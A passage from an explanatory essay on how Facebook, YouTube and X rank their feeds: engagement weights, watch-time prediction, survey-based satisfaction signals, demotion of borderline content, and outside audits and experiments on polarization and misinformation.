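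After the change, users saw less misinformation, disturbing content and graphic violence, and were as active on Facebook as before. The small share of points that came from angry reactions helps explain why activity didn't fall. According to a 2020 document, users left 429 million angry reactions a week, compared with 63 billion likes and 11 billion loves. Even at five points each, angry reactions would add only 2.1 billion points, compared with 63 billion from likes and 55 billion from loves. But they were concentrated on certain posts and could raise those posts' scores a lot.

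Other weights had the same problem. Until the 2020 changes, a comment containing only a full stop counted as much as 15 likes, and people posted such comments to push posts up the feed. Live video, which Facebook wanted to promote, could get a weight of up to 600.

The scores also had no upper limit. An average post scored a few hundred, but a few reached a billion. When Facebook's systems classified a post as harmful, they might halve its score. That would push most posts far down the feed, but a post that had scored a billion would still have a score high enough to rank first. It would take about 22 halvings to bring its score down to 300.

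### Removing the credit for reshares

In spring 2020 Facebook stopped counting predicted downstream reshares and comments for posts about civic issues and health, after tests showed that this reduced false content. The change relies on a classifier to recognize such posts. Facebook's *Big Levers Ranking Experiment*, a leaked note from a team working on societal violence, says the civic classifier missed much of the civic content in many countries at risk of unrest. The team planned a one-month test in those countries that would stop counting predicted downstream reshares and comments for all posts and add two limits on reshares. The team preferred measures that ignore what a post says, partly because they are easier to defend than decisions about individual posts.

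Anna Stepanov, who led a team working on these problems, proposed a wider change to Zuckerberg in April 2020. According to her memo, he was open to testing it, but "we wouldn't launch if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact". The change was meant to correct a fault in what MSI rewarded, but it could launch only if it didn't lower MSI by much. Removing hostile comments will usually lower a score that counts them, so a more effective fix would be more likely to fail that test.

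Facebook defended both its motives and its method. In *What the Wall Street Journal Got Wrong*, Clegg (2021), then Facebook's vice-president for global affairs, called it "just plain false" that the company ignored inconvenient research, and argued that some proposed fixes had drawbacks that outweighed their benefits. He did not dispute the point values. A spokeswoman told Metz that Facebook had tested several versions before launch and kept refining the formula. A spokesman, Andy Stone, said that a ranking change was not the source of the world's divisions, and that certain partisan divisions in "our society" had been growing for decades before Facebook existed.

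Stone is probably right, but Facebook's own researchers had made the narrower claim that the ranking rewarded publishers and parties for being more divisive than they would otherwise have been. The company also did not show that MSI had achieved its original purpose. Stray and colleagues described MSI in 2021 as an explicit proxy for well-being and noted that no information about outcomes had been published.

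### Asking users which news outlets to trust

Facebook tried a different way of scoring news in the same month that it announced MSI. Zuckerberg didn't want the company to decide which outlets were trustworthy, and he thought outside experts wouldn't solve the problem of objectivity, so he proposed asking users. In a two-question survey, users reported whether they recognized a website and how much they trusted it, from "entirely" to "not at all". Zuckerberg wanted to find outlets trusted across society, including by people who didn't read them. In May 2018 he told news executives that Facebook had started using the answers to promote or suppress outlets.

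The two answers can be combined in more than one way, and Facebook did not publish the formula it used. Suppose 20 people in 100 know a partisan site and 18 of them trust it, while 90 know a national newspaper and 54 of them trust it. Among people who know each outlet, the partisan site scores higher, 90% to 60%. If people who don't know an outlet count as not trusting it, the newspaper scores higher, 54% to 18%.

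In 2019 the psychologists Gordon Pennycook and David Rand tested how good such ratings are. They asked two groups of Americans, of 1,010 and 970 people, how much they trusted 60 outlets, including mainstream news organizations, highly partisan sites and sites that publish made-up stories. Republicans trusted the mainstream outlets less than Democrats did, but both rated them well above the other two kinds. When the researchers weighted the two parties equally, the public's ratings had a correlation of 0.90 with those of professional fact-checkers.

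The ratings worked much less well when Pennycook and Rand excluded people who didn't know the outlet. Unfamiliarity was useful evidence against an outlet, because most people have heard of the large news organizations and few have heard of a site that invents stories. But it would count equally against a careful local newspaper or an outlet founded last year. New pages have the same difficulty under PageRank.

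People might also answer differently if they knew their ratings affected the feed. Ziv Epstein, Pennycook and Rand tested this in 2020 with 984 Americans, telling half of them that their answers would inform social media rankings. The two parties' ratings differed more in that half, but people still trusted mainstream outlets much more than other outlets, and their ratings still agreed closely with the fact-checkers'.

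That result is encouraging, but it covers only one kind of gaming. The participants answered a single survey, and no campaign urged them to rate an outlet up or down. Choosing respondents at random would make such campaigns harder, because an outlet couldn't just send its readers to vote. Like Google's site-level score, the method gives a newspaper's careful investigation the same score as its worst opinion column.

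### The publisher score after the 2020 election

Facebook also had an internal score for publishers called *news ecosystem quality*, based on signals about the quality of their journalism. It normally carried little weight in ranking the feed. In November 2020, the *New York Times* reported that Zuckerberg had agreed to increase its weight shortly after the American presidential election, when false claims of fraud were spreading. Large outlets such as CNN and NPR became more visible, and partisan pages such as Breitbart on the right and Occupy Democrats on the left became less so. Some employees asked to keep this "nicer news feed", but Facebook said the change had always been temporary.

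The same report described an experiment in which Facebook asked users whether posts were good or bad for the world. Posts that many people saw were more often rated bad, so engineers trained a model to predict which posts users would rate bad and ranked those posts lower. Users then opened Facebook less often, and the company adopted a weaker version that didn't have this effect. Both cases show that Facebook could measure something closer to quality than comments and reactions, but its reluctance to lose activity limited how much it used those measures.

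### The 2020 election experiments

The leaked documents show what Facebook's staff believed about the feed, but most of the data behind them remain private. A set of experiments around the 2020 election gives better evidence about individual users. Academics designed the experiments with researchers at Meta, Facebook's parent company, and ran them on American adults who agreed to take part and answered surveys about politics.

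In one experiment, Andrew Guess and colleagues replaced the ranked feed with a chronological one for three months, starting in late September 2020. The samples were about 23,400 people on Facebook and 21,400 on Instagram. People with the chronological feed spent about 20% less time on Facebook, and about 10% less on Instagram, than those who kept the ranked feed.

On Facebook, the chronological feed showed about 15% more political content than the ranked feed, about 69% more content from untrustworthy sources, and roughly half as much uncivil content. So the ranked feed of late 2020 seems to have favoured incivility, as Facebook's staff had feared, while filtering out some unreliable sources. The researchers detected no significant effect on polarization, political knowledge or other main attitudes.

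A second experiment removed reshared posts from the feeds of a group drawn from about 23,400 Facebook users, again for three months. The group saw much less political news, including news from untrustworthy sources, and clicked and reacted less. They also knew less about current news by the end, so reshares had evidently been spreading true information as well as false. Removing reshares did not measurably change polarization or political attitudes either.

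When the results appeared in July 2023, Clegg said they showed "little evidence" that key features of Meta's platforms alone cause harmful polarization (Fortune, 2023). Katie Harbath, a former public policy director at Facebook who had no part in the research, concluded more cautiously that there is no simple solution.

Clegg's reading goes further than the experiments allow. Three months is a short time to change someone's politics, especially at the height of a presidential campaign. The experiments also couldn't test the main complaint in the leaked documents. If a Polish party writes angrier posts because the algorithm rewards them, switching one reader to a chronological feed doesn't change what the party writes, only the order in which that reader sees it. Only changing the feed for a whole country could show what publishers and parties would do under different rules.

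### The emergency measures

The control group's feed was also unusual because Facebook had introduced temporary measures against misinformation around the election, including the extra weight for publisher quality. In 2024 Chhandak Bagchi and colleagues used separate Facebook data to show that the share of views going to untrustworthy news fell by about a quarter while the measures were in force. They argued that readers could wrongly conclude that Facebook's normal algorithm protects people from misinformation better than a chronological feed does.

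Clegg's own account supports their point about timing. In an interview transcribed by Media Matters, a group that monitors the press, he said Facebook kept the "vast majority" of the measures until the inauguration in January 2021. The experiment ended in December, so the measures were in place for about half of it.

Guess and colleagues stood by their findings. The experiment compared the feeds people actually had during those months, and they had warned in the original paper that the results might differ at another time. This answers the criticism that the comparison was wrong, but it also means accepting that the comparison doesn't describe the ordinary feed.

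If the measures cut untrustworthy content in the ranked feed by 24% and didn't affect the chronological feed, the 69% difference between the two would, very roughly, have been 28% without them (1.69 × 0.76 = 1.28). The measures covered only part of the period, so the correction should be smaller. But the ranked feed also changed in other ways before and after the experiment, and the data can't show how the two feeds would have compared in 2018, for example, when an angry reaction still counted as much as four or five likes.

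The objection matters less for the findings on attitudes. Both experiments greatly changed what people saw without measurably changing their opinions, and a somewhat larger difference in misinformation might not have changed them either. The objection matters most for anyone citing the study as evidence that engagement ranking reduces misinformation, because Facebook had deliberately adjusted its ranking in late 2020 to do that.

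### What the feed optimizes in 2025 and 2026

After the election Facebook moved away from politics and news. In August 2021 it said it was expanding tests that gave less weight to predicted comments and shares on political posts. *Changes to the Facebook Algorithm Decreased News Visibility Between 2021-2024* (2025) describes changes that pushed down news and civic content, and notes the worry that people who see less news will know less and believe more falsehoods.

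Meta reversed part of this policy in January 2025. It ended its American fact-checking programme and said it would rank political posts from accounts people follow more like other posts. Platformer's *Meta just flipped the switch that prevents misinformation from spreading* reported that the company had also told its ranking teams to stop penalizing misinformation. A false story that attracts comments can therefore keep its full score, which a fact-checker's verdict could have reduced before 2025.

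The feed now mainly predicts what each user will find interesting. Meta says it uses explicit signals, such as likes, comments and reshares, and implicit ones, such as viewing a post, to predict "what's meaningful to you". In 2018 "meaningful" referred to an exchange between two people, but it can now describe one person watching a stranger's video.

That is how people spend much of their time on the platform. At the antitrust trial that began in April 2025, Meta argued that it was no longer mainly a network of friends. It reported that posts from friends took up 17% of the time people spent on Facebook, down from 22% two years earlier, and 7% on Instagram. In 2018 Zuckerberg had presented a fall in time spent as a tradeoff for a healthier feed, but in July 2025 he told investors that better recommendations had increased time spent on Facebook by 5% in a single quarter.

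Meta still uses surveys in ranking. In January 2026 its engineers described a model for Reels, its short videos, that predicts whether users would say a video matches their interests. They train it on answers from a small random sample of viewers and use its predictions as an extra signal in ranking. The answers are a better guide to interest than watch time alone, since people can watch a video to the end without caring about it. But they don't show whether watching brought anyone closer to a friend or made them feel better, which were the reasons Facebook gave for the 2018 change. Meta has not published its current weights, so outsiders can't tell how much a comment still counts compared with a minute of video.

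## How YouTube moved from views to watch time, surveys and authoritative sources

YouTube has changed the goal of its recommendations several times and has publicly explained most of the changes. In 2008 it ranked videos by overall popularity, so someone who mostly watched cooking videos saw the same sports and music videos as everyone else. YouTube said in 2021 that few people watched these videos. The company then began matching viewers with others who had similar habits. By January 2018, recommendations drove 70% of watch time, according to a CNET report cited in *Auditing the Impact of Cross-Site Web Tracking on YouTube* (2026).

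### From views to watch time

YouTube first judged its recommendations by views, and a view begins with a click on a title and thumbnail. In Business Insider's *The 'terrifying' moment in 2012 when YouTube changed its entire philosophy*, the engineer Cristos Goodrow describes a viewer who wants to see a famous punch from a fight. The first video shows a man in his living room talking about the punch, and the next few are similar. The viewer gets more frustrated with each click, but the system recorded each of those clicks as a success.

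In March 2012 YouTube switched its recommendations from views to watch time. YouTube's *Changes to Related and Recommended Videos* (2012) asked readers whether they would recommend the 20 television shows they had flipped past or the ones they had watched to the end. Adweek's *YouTube Puts More Focus On Time Watched Over Views* reported that search followed later that year. Views fell by 20% immediately, while the time people spent watching rose.

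YouTube took longer viewing as a sign that people were happier. It also wanted to compete with television and told creators that longer viewing would bring them more revenue. More watch time would help YouTube compete with television even if people kept watching out of habit.

Creators soon tried to game the new measure. Some made shorter videos so that more viewers would reach the end, and others made longer ones to collect more minutes. YouTube told them that neither would work, because it counted how much a video added to the whole viewing session. Under that rule, a three-minute video that leads to half an hour of further viewing counts for more than a ten-minute video that leads to none.

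### Predicting minutes with a click model

*Deep Neural Networks for YouTube Recommendations* (Covington et al., 2016) describes how the system predicted watch time. It used an adapted form of *logistic regression*, a standard method for predicting yes-or-no outcomes such as clicks. The standard method computes a number z from facts about the viewer and the video, and turns z into a probability p = e^z / (1 + e^z). The *odds*, p / (1 − p), therefore equal e^z.

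Their change was to the weights in training. Each click counts as much as the time the viewer then spent watching, and each time a viewer ignores the video counts as 1. Suppose YouTube shows a video N times to similar viewers, and k of them click and watch for T₁, T₂, … Tₖ minutes. Training looks for the p that maximizes

(ΣTᵢ) · log(p) + (N − k) · log(1 − p)

At the maximum the slope is zero, so ΣTᵢ / p = (N − k) / (1 − p). Rearranging this gives

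odds = p / (1 − p) = ΣTᵢ / (N − k)

YouTube wants to predict the expected watch time each time it shows the video, ΣTᵢ / N. The odds learned by the model, ΣTᵢ / (N − k), differ only in the denominator, and N − k is almost the same as N when few of the N showings lead to one of the k clicks. *Predicting Watch Time like YouTube via Weighted Logistic Regression*, a blog post, explains in more detail this argument, which the paper covers only briefly.

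| Video, shown 1,000 times | Clicks | Minutes per click | Expected minutes per showing | Learned odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Man talking about the punch | 60 | 0.5 | 0.030 | 30/940 = 0.032 |
| Footage of the punch | 30 | 8 | 0.240 | 240/970 = 0.247 |

A system that ranks by clicks would score the video of the man in his living room twice as high as the footage. Ranking by the odds would instead score the footage almost eight times as high as his video, and the odds are within about 6% of the true expected watch times.

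The approximation breaks down when many people click. If half of viewers click on a video and watch for 2 minutes, the expected watch time is 1 minute but the odds are 2. If a tenth of viewers click on another video and watch for 12 minutes, the expected watch time is 1.2 minutes and the odds are 1.33. Ranking by the odds would put the first video ahead, although the second has the longer expected watch time. Covington and Adams say that click rates on YouTube are low enough to avoid this problem.

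### Likes and hand-set weights

Ranking by watch time didn't get rid of clickbait. In January 2019 YouTube recalled that viewers had become frustrated with titles such as "You won't believe what happens next!" Such titles survived partly because expected watch time is the click rate multiplied by the minutes watched per click, so a title that doubles the clicks also doubles expected watch time if people stay as long as before.

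People can also regret the time they spend. In its 2021 post, YouTube gave the example of staying up late watching random videos instead of learning a language. A spokeswoman told Fortune (2019) that the company had changed its recommendations in 2016 to "focus on satisfaction", which it gauged by surveys, shares, likes and dislikes. Fortune also reported, citing unnamed sources, that YouTube had two new internal metrics, total time on the site and "quality watch time", which influenced search results and advertising too.

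*Recommending What Video to Watch Next* (Kumthekar, Nath and colleagues, 2019) describes a system that predicts different viewer behaviors separately. According to *Zhao 2019*, a set of notes on the paper, clicks and viewing time count as engagement, while likes and shares count as satisfaction. The predictions share several small networks, called experts, but each combines them in its own way. The model can therefore learn to predict more clicks for a shocking title without also predicting more likes.

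The system also has a small side model for position bias. During training, this model estimates how much a video's place in the list affects whether people click it. YouTube leaves that effect out when it ranks videos.

Engineers manually set the weights that combine the predictions (Elfrink, 2019, *How YouTube is Recommending Your Next Video*). Suppose the score is a simple weighted sum, and video A has an expected watch time of 6 minutes and a 1% chance of a like, while video B has an expected watch time of 4 minutes and a 5% chance of a like. With a weight of 1 per minute and w per like, A scores 6 + 0.01w and B scores 4 + 0.05w. B ranks first only if w is above 50, which means a like counts for more than 50 minutes of viewing.

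### Asking a few viewers and predicting the rest

YouTube also uses surveys to ask about value more directly. It asks some viewers to rate a video they have watched from one to five stars and then to explain the rating. Only time spent on videos rated four or five stars counts as what the company calls "valued watchtime". Time counts equally at either rating, so a long video rated four stars adds more than a short one rated five.

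Few viewers answer surveys. According to *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (2026), a video platform other than YouTube shows its questionnaire on about 0.5% of views and gets a response to fewer than 2% of those. That is less than one answer per 10,000 views, so a video would need at least a million views to collect 100 answers. YouTube uses the answers it has to train a model that predicts how everyone else would have rated each video.

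People who answer surveys may differ from people who don't. Suppose YouTube asks 5,000 heavy users and 5,000 occasional users about a video. Of the heavy users, 80% are satisfied and 4% answer. Of the occasional users, 50% are satisfied and 1% answer. YouTube then gets 200 answers from heavy users and 50 from occasional users. Of these 250 answers, 185, or 74%, are positive, but only 65% of all 10,000 people are satisfied.

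*USM* (2024), a paper on surveys in recommendation systems, corrects for this with inverse-propensity weighting, which researchers also use for clicks. A second model predicts each person's chance of answering, and each answer counts in inverse proportion to that chance. In the example, heavy users' answers count 25 times and occasional users' answers count 100 times, which brings the estimate back to 65%.

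But the correction only works for differences that appear in the second model's data. If two people have identical viewing histories and only the annoyed one answers, the model gives both the same chance of answering and the bias remains. YouTube's accuracy check has the same limit. YouTube holds back some survey answers and compares them with the predicted answers, which tests the predictions on people who answer surveys and not on the much larger number who ignore them.

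Viewers can also reject a recommendation without waiting for a survey, if they know how. *How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos* (2023) surveyed 274 people and weighted the results to match the age and gender of American adults who use YouTube. About 94% knew about the dislike button, but another control was unknown to almost 44%. If someone doesn't use a control, YouTube can't tell whether they are content with their recommendations or don't know the control exists.

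### Replacing the hand-set formula

The ranking formula got harder to manage as YouTube added signals. By the time of *Learned Ranking Function* (Wu, Chang and colleagues, 2024), an automated search was choosing the weights, and every new signal made that search harder. The paper describes how YouTube replaced the formula with a small neural network that takes the predictions as inputs and is optimized for long-term satisfaction.

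The new system imagines a viewer going down a list of videos. At each one the viewer clicks, gives up on the list or looks at the next video. Wu and colleagues prove that, under this model, the best order sorts videos by

P(click) / (P(click) + P(leave)) × lift

Lift is the satisfaction expected after a click minus the satisfaction expected if the viewer gives up on the list. The second amount isn't zero, because the viewer may come back later through the homepage or a search.

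Suppose video A has a 10% chance of a click, a 10% chance of driving the viewer away and a lift of 4. Video B has a 5% chance of a click, a 1% chance of driving the viewer away and a lift of 3. A scores 10/(10 + 10) × 4 = 2 and B scores 5/(5 + 1) × 3 = 2.5, so B goes first. A is more likely to be clicked and more satisfying once clicked, but putting it first would drive away 10% of viewers before they reached B.

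In live tests, the first version raised YouTube's satisfaction metric by 0.21% (95% confidence interval 0.04% to 0.38%). Adding the model of viewers who click or leave raised it by another 0.66%. In a further test, engineers set the value of leaving the list to zero. Satisfaction from the list beside the video rose by 0.2%, so a team that measured only its own list would have launched the change, but satisfaction across YouTube fell by 0.46%.

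The system treats secondary goals as constraints and adjusts their weights automatically to keep each one above a minimum. This made the trade-offs more stable. The same change to the model moved one secondary measure by 13.15% before the new method and 1.46% after it. People still have to choose the constraints, which they do through live experiments. YouTube measures all the gains with its own satisfaction metric, so they don't show how well that metric matches what viewers value.

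### Labelling authority and borderline videos

Viewers can be satisfied with false videos, and YouTube gives the example of someone who reports being very satisfied with a video claiming that the Earth is flat. For such topics, the company decided that satisfaction was the wrong goal, no matter how accurately it was measured.

In 2017 YouTube began prioritizing *authoritative* sources when people looked for news and information. *The Four Rs of Responsibility, Part 2*, a YouTube post from December 2019, names CNN, Fox News, Jovem Pan, India Today and the *Guardian* as examples. In January 2019 YouTube also began to demote *borderline* videos, which come close to breaking its rules, and videos that could misinform people in harmful ways. Its examples were fake miracle cures, flat-Earth claims and blatantly false accounts of the September 11 attacks.

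Outside evaluators label the videos, following public guidelines much as Google's search raters do. They judge a video's authority by whether it delivers what it promises, the expertise its subject needs, the reputation of the speaker and channel, and whether it is satire. They judge whether a video is borderline by considering whether it is inaccurate, deceptive, intolerant or potentially harmful. Each video gets up to nine opinions, and doctors assess videos about specific medical treatments.

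YouTube then trains classifiers on the evaluators' consensus and applies them to hundreds of thousands of hours of video a day. It gives news and information videos more promotion if they have higher authority scores, and demotes videos labeled borderline. For music and entertainment, YouTube continued to rely on relevance, newness and popularity.

Borderline videos are rare, so even a good classifier can wrongly flag many ordinary ones. Suppose 500 of 100,000 videos are borderline, and a classifier catches 90% of them but also flags 1% of the rest. It flags 450 borderline videos and 995 ordinary ones, so more than two-thirds of the videos it demotes are ordinary. YouTube's posts about the system don't include its actual error rates.

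New misinformation is even harder to detect because there are fewer examples to train on, according to YouTube's *Inside Responsibility*. The company planned to add keywords in more languages and information from regional analysts to find stories that its main classifier missed.

### What the 70% drop measures

YouTube reported that its changes had cut watch time of borderline content by 70%. The figure covers only US viewing that came from recommendations for channels the viewer didn't subscribe to. It compares the average for 28 days in September and October 2019 with the level when the demotions began that January.

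The 70% drop covers only borderline viewing that came from recommendations to non-subscribers, and leaves out viewing from searches, subscriptions and links on other websites. If those recommendations had accounted for 40 of every 100 hours of borderline viewing, a 70% drop would cut them to 12 hours and the total to 72. YouTube said in 2021 that most borderline viewing came from other sources, but gave no breakdown. The figure also depends on what YouTube considers borderline, so a conspiracy video that its classifiers miss may be neither demoted nor counted.

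An outside test found a smaller lasting change. In *A Longitudinal Analysis of YouTube's Promotion of Conspiracy Videos*, Marc Faddoul, Guillaume Chaslot and Hany Farid (2020) applied their own classifier to about 8 million recommendations collected over 15 months. Recommendations of conspiracy videos became much rarer in early 2019 and then partly recovered, ending about 40% below their level at the time of YouTube's announcement. The researchers counted recommendations rather than viewing time and didn't use real viewers' histories, so their result doesn't contradict YouTube's.

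YouTube aimed to keep recommendation-driven views of borderline content below 0.5% of all views. Many people could still come across such videos at that rate. If 0.5% of recommendations were borderline and spread evenly, someone who saw 100 recommendations would have a 39% chance of seeing at least one.

### What outside audits found

Researchers often study recommendations with *sock puppets*, programs that pose as viewers with invented histories. Haroon and colleagues (2023) ran 100,000 of them to see where recommendations led people with different politics. Recommendations didn't become meaningfully more extreme as the sock puppets followed them. At most 2.5% of recommendations came from channels the researchers considered problematic, such as those promoting conspiracy theories, but about 36% of the sock puppets received at least one.

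Sock puppets can show what YouTube recommends, but not what people choose to watch. Chen, Nyhan and colleagues (2023) recorded the browsing of 1,181 Americans in 2020. Most viewing of extremist and related channels came from a small group, mostly people who already held strong racial or gender resentment. They often subscribed to these channels or followed links to them from other sites. People who didn't subscribe rarely saw the channels recommended. YouTube had started the demotions more than a year earlier, so the study can't show how recommendations affected viewing before 2019.

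*A Survey of Information Disorder on Video-Sharing Platforms* (2025) reviewed audits and found that a viewer's watch history can create a bubble of conspiracy videos, while personal attributes have limited influence.

A more recent audit, *From institutional journalism to political extremes* (2026), followed chains of up to five recommendations during the 2022 French presidential campaign. With each step, established news outlets became less visible and channels that make videos specifically for YouTube became more visible. Once a chain reached such a channel, it rarely led back to traditional journalism. The paper attributes this to YouTube's emphasis on engagement, but a record of recommendations isn't enough to rule out a simpler cause, such as viewers of one such channel liking others.

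*A Keyframe-Based Approach for Auditing Bias in YouTube Shorts Recommendations* (2025) compared still images from recommended short videos. Recommendations that began with the South China Sea, a politically sensitive topic, drifted far from it, while those that began with general content drifted less. The study measured changes in topic rather than accuracy, so it can't show whether the authority labels work.

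The labels also don't account for language. In Kyrgyzstan, people raising children wanted to know whether YouTube steered them away from Kyrgyz videos. *Empire Amplifier* (2026) used sock puppets to measure how much Kyrgyz, Russian and English content YouTube promoted to new users. A Russian cartoon could be harmless, satisfying and from a reputable channel but still be wrong for a family that wants its children to hear Kyrgyz.

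### Too much demotion or too little

Critics on the right objected that YouTube was punishing people who had broken no rules. NewsBusters' *YouTube Made 30 Changes to Lower ‘Borderline’ Video Views by 70 Percent* (2019) argued that this contradicted YouTube's claim to be an open platform. Holtvluwer, in *YouTube attempts to improve recommendations by burying controversial, borderline content*, warned that outsiders would slowly lose their place in public debate unless the company set out clear standards.

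YouTube replied that demoted videos stay on the site, where people can still find them through search and subscriptions, and that its evaluators use public guidelines. This reply answers the charge of censorship better than the charge of favouritism. On average, 93% of the top ten results for "Brexit" came from high-authority channels. Evaluators also judge a channel partly by its reputation, which new channels lack.

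The French audit partly conflicts with the complaint, because established outlets appeared less often as the recommendations continued. Both findings can be true if authority labels have the most influence on news searches, and viewers' past choices have more influence on later recommendations.

The opposite criticism is that harmful videos remain available. Demotion does little to stop people from reaching them through subscriptions and outside links, which were the main routes to extremist channels in the study by Chen and colleagues. YouTube considered disabling the share button for borderline videos. But its product chief, Neal Mohan, wrote in a post quoted by Tubefilter that the company worried this would restrict viewers' freedom, because sharing a link is an active choice and watching a recommendation is more passive. YouTube said it did not remove the videos altogether because misinformation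 changes quickly and people often disagree about what it is.

The company also denied that it profited from such content. It said many advertisers avoid borderline videos, and watch time rose by 0.5% over two and a half months when it demoted tabloid-style videos. This is some evidence that quality and engagement don't always conflict, but tabloid videos differ from conspiracy videos, and YouTube published no equivalent figure for the latter.

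### The new wording in 2025 and 2026

YouTube has since relaxed some of its rules on misinformation. In a September 2025 letter, its parent company, Alphabet, told the House Judiciary Committee that it would let creators return after bans for false claims about COVID or elections, according to Cheddar's *YouTube to start bringing back creators banned for misinformation*. Alphabet added that YouTube "will not empower third-party fact-checkers", according to EMARKETER's *YouTube will reinstate accounts banned for Biden-era misinformation violations*. The next month Raskin (2025), a Democrat on the committee, sent Mohan, by then YouTube's chief executive, testimony from an employee who did not recall any official pressuring the team.

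YouTube made other rules stricter. In October 2025 it began removing videos that falsely claim nicotine isn't addictive or harmful. That July, it had closed its Trending page, the single list of popular videos that its recommendations began with.

YouTube has changed how it describes authority. In mid-2025 it still used the words "authoritative" and "borderline", and listed news, politics, medicine and science as topics where authority mattered. By June 2026, its *Recommendations* page used the term "high-quality" for voices and listed news, personal finance, medicine and science. The page didn't mention politics or borderline videos. The new wording doesn't prove that the ranking changed, and political videos may still count as news.

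YouTube also changed how it describes the evaluators' work. In 2021 it said they assessed the quality of information. On the 2026 page, it says they help the company understand how "an average viewer might perceive the content". Like Google's raters, an average viewer often can't tell whether medical advice is correct. If the new wording describes what evaluators now do, their ratings are closer to another satisfaction survey, on topics where YouTube had decided that satisfaction wasn't enough.

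## How X's engagement ranking compares with what users say they want

X, formerly Twitter, still ranks its main feed by what it predicts readers will do, and it has published the formula. Researchers have separately asked users whether they want the posts this ranking selects. This lets us compare what economists call *revealed preferences*, which are wants inferred from what people do, with *stated preferences*, which are wants people report when asked.

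### The weights Twitter published in 2023

Twitter's 2023 code scored each tweet with a weighted sum of predicted actions. Social Media Today listed the positive weights.

| Predicted action | Weight |
|---|---|
| Reply that the tweet's author then engages with | 75 |
| Reply | 13.5 |
| Opening the author's profile and liking or replying to a tweet | 12 |
| Opening the conversation and liking or replying | 11 |
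| Opening the conversation and staying at least two minutes | 10 |
| Retweet | 1 |
| Like | 0.5 |
| Watching at least half of a video | 0.005 |

A reply counted as much as 27 likes, and one that drew a response from the author as much as 150. As with Facebook's points for comments, it made no difference whether the reply was friendly, so a tweet's score rose if the system expected a reader to argue with it. The score fell if the system expected the reader to report the tweet, with a weight of roughly −369 according to the newsletter helloai. These numbers are a snapshot, since Twitter had already updated the file once by the time Narayanan analysed it.

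Twitter also adjusted scores with hand-written rules that weren't based on predicted actions. CSMaP, a research centre at New York University, noted that paying for a subscription could double an author's score among people who didn't follow them and quadruple it among people who did. Twitter soon deleted another part of the published code, which counted how often it showed tweets from particular groups of users.

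### What the 2026 system predicts

X replaced most of this system in the version it released in January 2026. X (2026) described the new system in notes published with an update on 15 May. The system collects recent posts from accounts the reader follows and searches the rest of the site for posts whose vectors are close to the reader's, much as Google's RankEmbed matches pages to queries. A transformer, the kind of neural network behind chatbots, then uses the reader's history of likes, replies and other actions to predict 15 actions for each post.

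Eleven of these actions can raise the score: liking, replying, reposting, quoting, sharing, clicking on the post, opening the author's profile, watching a video, enlarging a photo, lingering, and following the author. The other four lower it: choosing "not interested", muting, blocking, and reporting. The final score is still a weighted sum.

X says in the notes that it has eliminated "every single hand-engineered feature and most heuristics". Engineers had designed hundreds of these features, or signals, for the old ranker. The new model learns from the reader's history instead.

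Several hand-written rules remain. The system drops old posts, posts the reader has already seen, and posts containing words the reader has muted. Because it scores each post independently, a separate step lowers the scores of repeated posts by the same author. Another step adjusts the scores of posts from accounts the reader doesn't follow. The notes list no multiplier for subscribers, although the system still looks up whether an author is verified.

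People also still choose the weights. Antipov (2026) reports in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* ("Copying a link is worth 40 times a like") that X added its working weights and bonuses for new authors to the code on 13 August 2026. A like still counts 0.5 and a repost 1, but a reply has fallen from 13.5 to 5, or 10 likes. A reply counts 20 if the two people follow each other, and copying a link to the post also counts 20. A report counts −234, muting the author −58.8, "not interested" −43.2 and blocking the author −31.2. X updates these numbers, so they may change again.

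The negative weights affect scores less than their size suggests, because the events they penalize are rare. If the model predicts a 1 in 10,000 chance of a report, the post loses 0.023 points, and a 5% chance of a like adds more than that.

X let outside researchers review the August code before releasing it, but kept some parts private, including the systems that use its language model Grok to predict whether a post breaks the rules. According to Business Standard's *X opens algorithm to public that determines how posts are ranked, filtered*, the company said spammers could use them to get around its rules.

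Gregor Wiedemann, who studies social media, considers the transformer-based version less transparent than people might assume, according to the Leibniz Institute for Media Research's *Code of X's Algorithm Published*. Anyone could read the subscriber multiplier in the 2023 code, but a preference that a model has learned is spread across its internal numbers. The published weight on a reply also doesn't show which posts the model predicts people will reply to, so researchers have to look at real feeds to find out.

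### What 806 users thought of their timelines

For *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (2025), Milli, Carroll and colleagues collected two timelines from each of 806 American Twitter users in February 2023, weeks before Twitter published its code. A browser extension saved the first ten tweets the ranking algorithm had picked and covered the screen so that the user couldn't read them yet. At the same moment, the researchers fetched the ten latest tweets from accounts the user followed.

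Participants then answered questions about the tweets from both timelines, mixed in random order. For each tweet, they judged the author's emotions, reported their own, and said whether they wanted to see similar tweets on Twitter. If they considered a tweet political, they also judged whether its author was hostile to the other political side and said how the tweet made them feel about each side.

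The table shows how the ranked timeline differed from the chronological one, in standard deviations (SD), a measure of how widely the answers vary.

| Outcome | Difference in SD |
|---|---|
| Anger the author expressed, all tweets | +0.47 |
| Anger the author expressed, political tweets | +0.75 |
| Anger the reader felt, all tweets | +0.27 |
| Anger the reader felt, political tweets | +0.37 |
| Author's hostility to the other political side | +0.24 |
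| Reader's opinion of the other political side | −0.17 |
| Reader's opinion of their own political side | +0.08 |
| Reader wants such tweets, all tweets | +0.06 |
| Reader wants such tweets, political tweets | −0.18 |

If the answers followed a normal distribution, a difference of 0.47 SD would make the average ranked tweet angrier than about 68% of the chronological ones, where 50% would mean no difference. The difference in how much readers wanted the tweets was much smaller, at 0.06 SD, so readers would want the average ranked tweet more than about 52% of the chronological ones.

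Overall, users said they wanted the tweets picked by engagement ranking slightly more than those they would have seen without ranking, but they wanted its political picks less. Twitter's own experiments had shown that people spend more time on the site with the ranked timeline. A company that looked only at time spent would have missed that users were less happy with the political tweets it selected.

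Milli and colleagues expected the ranked timeline to make people happier and less angry, sad or anxious, because companies test whether their algorithms bring users back. This was the only one of their five main predictions to fail. Readers felt happier by 0.12 standard deviations, but they also felt angrier, sadder and more anxious.

The participants were younger and more Democratic than American Twitter users overall, and answering questions about 20 tweets is different from scrolling past them. The results were similar when GPT-4, a language model, judged the tweets' emotions and politics in place of the readers, so the findings on content don't depend only on how readers perceive their opponents.

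The algorithm also influences the chronological timeline, because people follow accounts they discover in the ranked one. If the ranking had already led people to follow angrier accounts, comparing the two timelines would understate the ranking's effect.

### Ranking the same tweets by what readers said they wanted

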